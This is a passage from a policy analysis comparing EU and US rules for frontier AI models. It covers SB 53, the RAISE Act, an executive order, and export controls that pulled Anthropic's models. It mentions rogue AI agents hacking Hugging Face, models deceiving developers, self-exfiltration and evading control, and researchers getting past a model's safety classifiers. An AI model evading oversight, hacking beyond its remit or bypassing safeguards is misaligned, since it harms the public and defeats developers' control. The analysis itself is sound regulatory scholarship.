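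Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgements, and have each company record what it decided and on what principle. Officials could then compare companies and question any whose choices stood out. Developers would still set their own thresholds, but lax ones would be easier to spot.

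## What American law requires before a powerful model is released

In the United States, too, a company can release a frontier model without a regulator's approval, but it has some legal duties before release, almost all of them under state law. Congress has passed no safety law for frontier models, and the main federal measure, Executive Order 14409, relies on developers to volunteer.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, and a similar law in Illinois takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028. The three laws share most of their definitions, often word for word.

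### Whom SB 53 covers

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold, so the law can apply before the model is finished.

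Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that pays for a huge training run with investors' money but still has little revenue would therefore be exempt from most of the law. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

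They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers through regulation. Instead, California's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. If a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations turned out to be dangerous, the state would have to pass new legislation to cover it, whereas the European Commission can designate such a model itself.

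### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 deals only with very large harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
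- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes dangers from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

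SB 53's definition appears to exclude attacks in which people supervise the model throughout. For example, a criminal gang could direct a model step by step through an attack that shuts down a hospital network and kills 60 patients. The EU's Code of Practice would cover that attack, because the Code's cyber risk includes models that help people carry out attacks. SB 53 also omits the manipulation of large populations, which the Code names as a risk.

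"Foreseeable" is an awkward word in a precautionary law, since precaution is meant for dangers not yet established. A developer would struggle to argue that cyberattacks or biological weapons were unforeseeable, because the legislature's findings mention both. It could more easily argue this about a kind of failure that no one had described before.

### What a developer has to publish

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company approaches:

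- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them
- reducing the risks it finds
- reviewing the results before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- protecting unreleased models from theft
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

SB 53 does not specify how good any of these arrangements must be. According to another California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill set no particular standards for safety plans and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The final law takes the same approach.

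The law still requires developers to follow their own frameworks. A company that skipped outside testing would break the law if its framework promised such testing before every release, but not if the framework let the company decide when to use it. Developers therefore have a legal reason to promise little, although customers and staff might trust them less if their frameworks are vague.

A company must review its framework at least once a year. It can weaken the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public may learn of a change a month after it took effect.

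Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to include only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

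Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This may be the law's most useful provision. A developer that finds a grave danger in testing can still release the model if its framework allows it, but it cannot lawfully tell the public that the tests went well.

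### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of incident count:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
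- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

In California, an event that has caused no harm counts as an incident only if a model deceived its developer and made a catastrophe materially more likely. If a model copied itself to an outside server without deceiving its developer or causing harm, the EU's Code would require a report within five days, but California would not require one.

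Employees may notice dangers that never become reportable incidents. SB 53 prohibits developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who warn the authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who raised a concern monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

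This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report illegal conduct, but a developer can release a dangerous model without breaking the law.

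Retaliation is also the only subject on which SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the developer, and the law has no similar rule for the safety of the model. Once an employee shows that speaking up probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* bases penalties on the severity of the violation, caps them at $1 million each, and allows only the attorney general to sue for them. Even the smallest company subject to these penalties, with revenue of $500 million, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum for one violation. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity. But the section names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would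 be breaking the law but would not face a fine.

### The first real test

OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but California concluded that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom made a mistake by vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and signing this narrower one.

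The main purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence, so the episode exposes a serious weakness in the law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma, since legislators can use what companies disclose to write better laws. Yet the law did not require a report on one of the year's most informative incidents. OpenAI published an account voluntarily, but a company with more to hide might have kept quiet.

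After its own cybersecurity incidents, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

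California has also passed two laws on outside checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that can assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents further recommendations from November, including compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment. Developers do not yet have to follow these recommendations.

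Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened an investigation into OpenAI in September without waiting for a new law, then served a subpoena for more details about the security of the company's models, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November the state sued, blaming the hack on OpenAI's lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices, Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

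SB 53 by itself would be of limited use in such a case. The state could seek penalties if OpenAI had broken its own framework, misled the public or failed to file a required document, but not for poor security alone, because the law sets no security standard. The suit may do more than SB 53 has to define what a developer owes the public, but it comes after the harm.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and negotiated amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original provisions with a close copy of SB 53. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents, and it requires the same framework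 and release reports. It applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

The differences mostly make New York's law stricter:

- **Incidents:** developers have 72 hours to report, where California allows 15 days. The clock starts once they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.
- **Internal use:** a developer that wants to report less often than every three months needs the state's agreement.
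- **Penalties:** the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
- **Regulator:** a new office in the Department of Financial Services can consider further reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature. Large developers pay its costs.

However, New York's law has no whistleblower provisions of its own, and its 72-hour deadline applies only to the same four kinds of incident. If the Hugging Face hack were repeated in 2027, it would probably go unreported there too.

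Under the RAISE Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, but does not cover what the model can do. Unlike a licensing scheme, the act does not provide for officials to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, in addition to any unpaid contribution to the office's costs.

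In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. In Illinois, the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections take effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

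The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version of the bill that one chamber passed, requires auditors to have expertise in the safety of frontier models and lets them see unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

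Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) sees the audit requirement as part of a wider move from disclosure to verification. Audits improve on disclosure alone because a regulator that relies on a company's own account may not notice a broken promise. But the audit only checks whether companies comply with their own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. A company with a weak framework could pass every year. The audit is also annual, so a developer could release several models between audits.

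The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will release frontier models in these states as well as elsewhere. A Texas resident, for example, benefits from a report that California requires. The standard depends on state legislatures, and it will last only if federal efforts to override them keep failing.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

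The federal government's main instrument concerns hacking. Section 3 of the order, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process with these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also set a threshold for what the order calls a "covered frontier model".
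2. A developer may ask whether a model under development meets that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model does meet it, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

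The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the release to the public. Hospitals and banks could have extra time to repair their systems after the government's review ends, but the order does not set a length for this second stage. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could stay within the order's terms by offering the government two days of access, well short of the 20 business days in the EU's Code.

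The benchmark has an advantage over the state laws because it measures what a model can do rather than how much computation went into it. A small model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws could qualify. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws, checks them and coordinates repairs. This would help protect the public even from models whose developers never took part.

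The order covers a much narrower range of dangers than the state laws do. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or that tended to escape its developer's control, would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. The 2025 Action Plan called for federal evaluation of both cyber and weapons risks, but section 3 of the order deals only with cyber risks. CAISI can examine other dangers by agreement with a developer, but the order does not give it a role by name. The order also creates no duty to assess risks from internal use or to report an accident.

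Section 3 ends with a clause stating that it does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Officials who found an alarming ability during the 30 days could therefore not use the section to delay the release. The clause limits only section 3, and the government has since held back particular models through export controls against Anthropic and a request to OpenAI.

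### The unpublished framework

The government finalised the voluntary framework in August 2026 and has not published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, has sued to obtain it.

The government has good reason to keep the benchmark classified. Published test questions could show foreign governments what American officials know about attacking computer systems, and a developer could train a model to do badly on them. The government has much less reason to keep the terms of its agreement with developers secret. Malicious code would be no easier to write if the public knew how long officials get access, whether they test safeguards as well as hacking ability, and what a developer promises to do after a bad result.

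The secrecy makes the framework hard to judge. It might be stricter than the order, for example if developers have agreed to wait until officials are satisfied. It might equally do little more than invite developers to share a model. Duball reports that by early October companies had also begun to adopt a "self-regulatory" safety framework that Trump had laid out. Developers can withdraw from either commitment, so neither protects the public as a law would.

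### Two models under both systems

The previous section's example model, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, counts as posing systemic risk in the EU but reaches only 36% of the American states' threshold. Later training could bring it to that threshold, but would have to add another 6.4 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the original amount.

By the same formula, a larger model with 2 trillion parameters, all of them in use for every token, and 30 trillion training tokens uses:

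6 × (2 × 10^12) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^26

This is 36 times the EU threshold and 3.6 times the states'. Suppose its developer has revenue of more than $500 million, has signed the EU's Code, and operates in California and New York. From January 2027 it will owe the following:

| Stage | European Union | California and New York | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that the model will; run lighter tests during development | Publish a safety framework and follow it; in New York, also file a disclosure statement | Nothing; may ask whether the model is "covered" |
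| Internal use | Under the Code, use the model only if the risk is acceptable | Send a summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months | Nothing |
| Release | Test fully, normally with outside evaluators; hold back if the risk is unacceptable; report to the AI Office, normally by release day | Publish a report with summaries of risk assessments and results by release day | Nothing; may offer up to 30 days' access if the model is "covered" |
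| Serious incident | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nothing under the order |

The developer of the smaller model would have to meet every requirement in the European column but none in the state column. It could still take part in the federal process if its model was good enough at hacking.

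A higher threshold helps officials focus on fewer models. But the states cannot extend their rule to a dangerous model below the threshold, so the rule depends more on computation being a good measure of danger.

The biggest difference for the larger model is at release. The Code calls for a developer to hold back a model with unacceptable risk, while the state laws leave that decision to the developer's own framework. The states give the public a right to read summaries of the results, so a university researcher can quickly point out a mistake in a Californian report. The European report is fuller, but it goes to officials.

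### How early the American rules act, and who has to prove what

The state laws do moderately well on timing. A company must have a framework before it releases a model, and this should include thresholds and a plan for reducing risks. But the company can publish its transparency report alongside the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object before release. The federal process gives officials up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. This is the earliest outside check in either the United States or the European Union, but it is voluntary and covers only cyber capabilities.

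The burden of proof stays mostly with the government. A developer has to produce information, but it does not have to show that its model is safe. If the attorney general thinks a release was reckless, the state must prove that the company violated its own framework, misled people or failed to make a required filing. The Code at least requires a written justification.

Disclosure can still prevent harm if it changes what developers do. In the worked example, a perfect test costs 10, and safe and dangerous models are equally likely. Releasing a safe model is worth 100, and releasing a dangerous one is worth −400. Suppose the developer must publish the result but may release the model anyway, and let *d* be the chance that the prospect of publicity makes it hold back a dangerous model. The value of testing and publishing is then:

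(0.5 × 100) + 0.5 × (1 − *d*) × (−400) − 10 = 200*d* − 160

Releasing the model without a test is worth −150, so the disclosure rule is an improvement if *d* is above 5%. In other words, the rule justifies the cost of the test if it changes more than one dangerous release in 20. Never releasing the model is worth 0, so the rule is better than that only if *d* is above 80%. If the law let officials block the release after a bad result, and they always did so, *d* would in effect rise to 100% and testing would be worth 40.

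People disagree sharply about SB 53 partly because they compare it with different alternatives. Supporters find it cheap and useful compared with having no rule, while critics find it far too weak compared with a rule that could stop a dangerous model. Both can be right, and the disagreement depends largely on how often a company would release a model it had found to be dangerous. A large company that has a reputation to protect and faces the threat of lawsuits might rarely do so, but one that is short of money or expects a rival to release first might do so more often.

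Nobody has good figures for *d*. The law's reporting system may eventually supply some evidence, since the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents every year from January 2027. The first report may contain very little because few incidents qualify. *Trust but Verify* recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and accepts that further measures should follow SB 53.

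## Whether a government can stop a dangerous model

Executive Order 14409 does not require AI models to be licensed. But ten days after the president issued it, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two newest models off the market, under a law that had never been used to restrict access to an AI model. The European Commission has had explicit power to have models recalled since August 2026, but by early December it had only asked developers questions.

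### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the Fable release several times and that nobody had objected.

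On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

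At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic, from both models unless the company obtained a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he allowed approved organisations, including more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, to use Mythos 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. In a letter, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the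 controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

US officials had meanwhile asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied and on 26 June began a preview for about 20 government-approved companies. It objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

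CAISI then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

### How well established the reasons are

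Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). He gave Anthropic no details. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk. He indicated that such assessments were CAISI's job, S&P Global (2026) reports. Two House Democrats and two House Republicans had already written to Lutnick asking for the technical evaluations and his criteria for lifting the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

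Most of what is known about Amazon's findings comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in playing them down. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings.

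David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave a much more serious account. He said that a trusted partner had shown that a user could turn Fable into a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026) presents both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and considers the facts unclear.

The design of Fable's safeguards helps reconcile the accounts. They include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. It argues that Amazon's method got past blocks within this margin but did not reach the dangerous abilities behind them. Thousands of hours of testing before release had found no "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

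An official could reply that if outsiders got into the safety margin two days after release, more determined attackers might soon get further, and that precaution means acting before anyone knows whether they can. The public evidence suggests that this bypass added little danger, but it gives much less indication of how close anyone was to a worse one.

The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects more harmless requests during routine programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, that rather weakens the case for the order, because the old safeguards were in place on 12 June.

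Less public information is available about GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI judged that the model was below the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework.

### How an export law reached a chatbot

The legal argument for the June order has four steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone exports sensitive goods, software or technology.
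2. Making a new rule takes time, so BIS can instead send a company an "is informed" letter. This imposes a licence requirement on that company at once, in confidence and without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.
3. An export does not have to cross a border. A company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California has, in law, exported it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".
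4. Letting a foreign national use Fable or Mythos over the internet counts as an export or release of the model, and therefore needs a licence.

The fourth step is the doubtful one. Fable's users send questions to Anthropic's servers and receive answers, but never see the model's weights or code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software on a server was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that under a 2016 rule, potential access to a technology is not alone a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

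The government has two possible answers. The first is that access to a model may give away some of its technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. But a determined engineer can also work backwards from an ordinary program to its source code, and the export rules don't treat sharing the program as a deemed export.

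The other answer, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some of a model's replies may themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build cyberattack tools. This would justify blocking those replies, but to justify blocking the whole model, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch them, which is in dispute.

The order was also broader than the regulation behind it. Lutnick relied on a provision about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but the order applied worldwide, barring even Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but considers the order's scope unprecedented.

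Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. It sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing, among other things, that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers. The case is harder to bring because Congress exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion can answer that Lutnick has said he may reimpose it. If the court does not rule, the next developer to receive such a letter will have to obey or risk penalties without knowing whether the order is lawful.

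Congress or the Commerce Department could settle the question openly. In November the department published a rule on remote access, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as covering chips and servers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. The rule controls what the hardware is used for, so the department doesn't have to claim that using a computer remotely is an export. The department can't use this approach for a model that runs in an American data centre on chips that nobody is exporting.

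### Precaution or arbitrary power

The June order was arguably the strongest precaution either government has taken against a frontier model. Officials acted about a day after receiving a warning, before anyone had shown that an attacker had used the bypass. The models stayed off the general market for 18 days, until Anthropic had satisfied the government, so the burden of proof was effectively on the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had long wanted the government to be able to do something like this. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing, and the company says it supports a power to block unsafe models under a clear statutory process.

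But the order does poorly against the European Commission's conditions for precaution, which are a reasonable standard even for an American measure. It was provisional, as the conditions require, but probably not proportionate. A better classifier dealt with the reported problem, and nobody needed to lose access to Mythos, which had never had Fable's safeguards. Officials can fairly reply that they asked for a fix first. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously.

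The order also seems to have been discriminatory. If Anthropic's tests are right, it left several models on the market that could do what Amazon had made Fable do. The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but as CEPA points out, it also hurt defenders, because it took a useful tool away from the people who repair software.

The government's relationship with Anthropic makes the motive for the export order hard to judge. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In August, a federal judge in California held that this label was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling did not concern the export order, which came from a different department. There is also some evidence that the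 order was not retaliatory, because officials restrained OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the White House, within two weeks and for a similar reason. However, they asked OpenAI rather than ordering it, and they ordered Anthropic only after it had declined to act voluntarily.

The delay to GPT-5.6 was the better precaution of the two. It came before the public release, so no customer lost a product they already relied on. It lasted 13 days, and selected companies had early access while officials tested the model. In terms of the earlier worked example, it was a short test whose result could change the decision, provided that OpenAI would have waited longer after a bad result.

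The debate over "de facto licensing" is mainly about whether OpenAI could have refused. A White House official said that the government neither requires nor grants permission, and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Kessler, however, told Congress that developers who skip the voluntary process now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the process is voluntary in name only, though it acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

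The critics are right about the pressure, but the arrangement is less orderly than "licensing" suggests. A drug company that applies for a licence knows what it must prove, receives reasons if it fails and can appeal. An AI developer under the present American system faces the same uncertainty about approval without those protections. The public is no better protected, because the government can hold back or allow a model without disclosing its reasons. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who blocks one company's model and allows a competitor's in which the president's family has invested. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but it would be hard to detect if the criteria were secret.

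### What the European Commission can do

The AI Act gives the European Commission a more orderly set of powers over general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office:

- **Request information (Article 91).** The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline. A developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers can be fined.
- **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model and even to source code. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.
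- **Require action (Article 93).** The Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Impose a fine (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, may also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel has to give reasons. The Commission may then use any of its powers, but it doesn't have to.

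The Act does not require the Commission to use these powers in order of severity. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, Article 93 attaches no such condition to the more drastic steps of restricting or recalling a model, which only have to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would still be unwise to recall a model without an evaluation, because EU courts require its measures to be proportionate and it would need evidence that a milder one would not be enough.

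A developer has several chances to avoid a recall. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer to reduce the risk. If the Commission accepts the offer, it can make the commitments binding and close the matter. Otherwise, the Commission must give its reasons and normally allow the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, though in an urgent case it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. The Act borrows these procedural rules from product safety law. The developer can then ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. A recall stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

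The Commission cannot switch off a model itself. If a developer refuses to withdraw one, the sanction under the Act is a fine of up to 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, and a start-up with sales of €50 million could lose 30% of a year's revenue. Fines this large would probably persuade most developers to comply, though a very rich company in a close race might think a few more months on the market worth the money.

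The Commission has given little sign that it is eager to order a recall. Its 2025 guidelines for developers describe enforcement as collaborative, staged and proportionate, which implies that it would try questions and negotiation first. In early December it was still at the first of those stages with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Speed against legal certainty

| | American export order | European recall |
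|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a day in June 2026 | Probably weeks; faster in an emergency |
| Legal basis | Disputed, because remote use may not be an export | Explicit in the AI Act, but untested |
| Criteria | Unpublished | Published, but very general |
| Hearing | None required before the letter | Normally at least ten working days |
| Appeal | Lawsuit on narrow grounds | Full challenge in the EU courts |
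| Who loses access | Foreign nationals everywhere; in June, everyone | Users in the EU |
| If the developer refuses | Civil penalties; prison for wilful violations | A fine |

The American order's worldwide effect was partly accidental. Export law gave Lutnick no power over American citizens using Fable in the United States, and they lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreign users. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a similar order would leave the model available to Americans, including criminals, and would be much less useful against dangers such as help with building biological weapons.

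A European recall has the opposite limitation. It covers only the EU market, so a developer could keep offering the model elsewhere, and a hacker in Brazil could still use it to attack a hospital in Belgium. The Commission would depend on the developer to withdraw the model more widely, or on other governments to act. Sobhan reports that after the June order, some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch" over technology that Europeans rely on. They were right, but that power could also help protect Europeans from a dangerous model.

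The worked example gives some idea of how fast a recall has to be. Releasing an untested model brought a gain of 100 and an expected loss of 250, for a total of −150. Let *r* be the share of that loss that a recall prevents, and assume, generously, that the recall costs none of the gain. Releasing the model at once is then worth:

100 − 250(1 − *r*) = 250*r* − 150

This is better than never releasing the model if *r* is above 60%, but better than testing first, which was worth 40, only if *r* is above 76%.

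Suppose the Commission gave a developer ten working days to answer questions, spent 20 on an evaluation and allowed ten for a hearing. A recall would then take eight weeks. If a disaster were equally likely on any day of a model's first year, a recall after eight weeks would still prevent about 85% of the expected loss, and one after three days, as with Fable, would prevent 99%.

The real figure is lower for two reasons. First, officials may not notice that a model is dangerous. If they catch only 70% of the dangerous ones, an eight-week recall prevents about 59% of the loss, just short of the 60% required. Second, the danger is unlikely to be spread evenly over the year. A model that is good at hacking may be most useful to attackers in its first weeks, before anyone has repaired the flaws it can find. If half the danger falls in the first eight weeks, *r* can't exceed 50% for an eight-week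 recall, even if officials catch every dangerous model. Speed therefore matters most for cyberattacks, the danger that prompted the American order, and the Commission would need to use its urgent procedure for them.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Both powers depend on the developer still controlling the model. Fable runs on computers that Anthropic owns or rents, so the company could switch it off within hours. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control.

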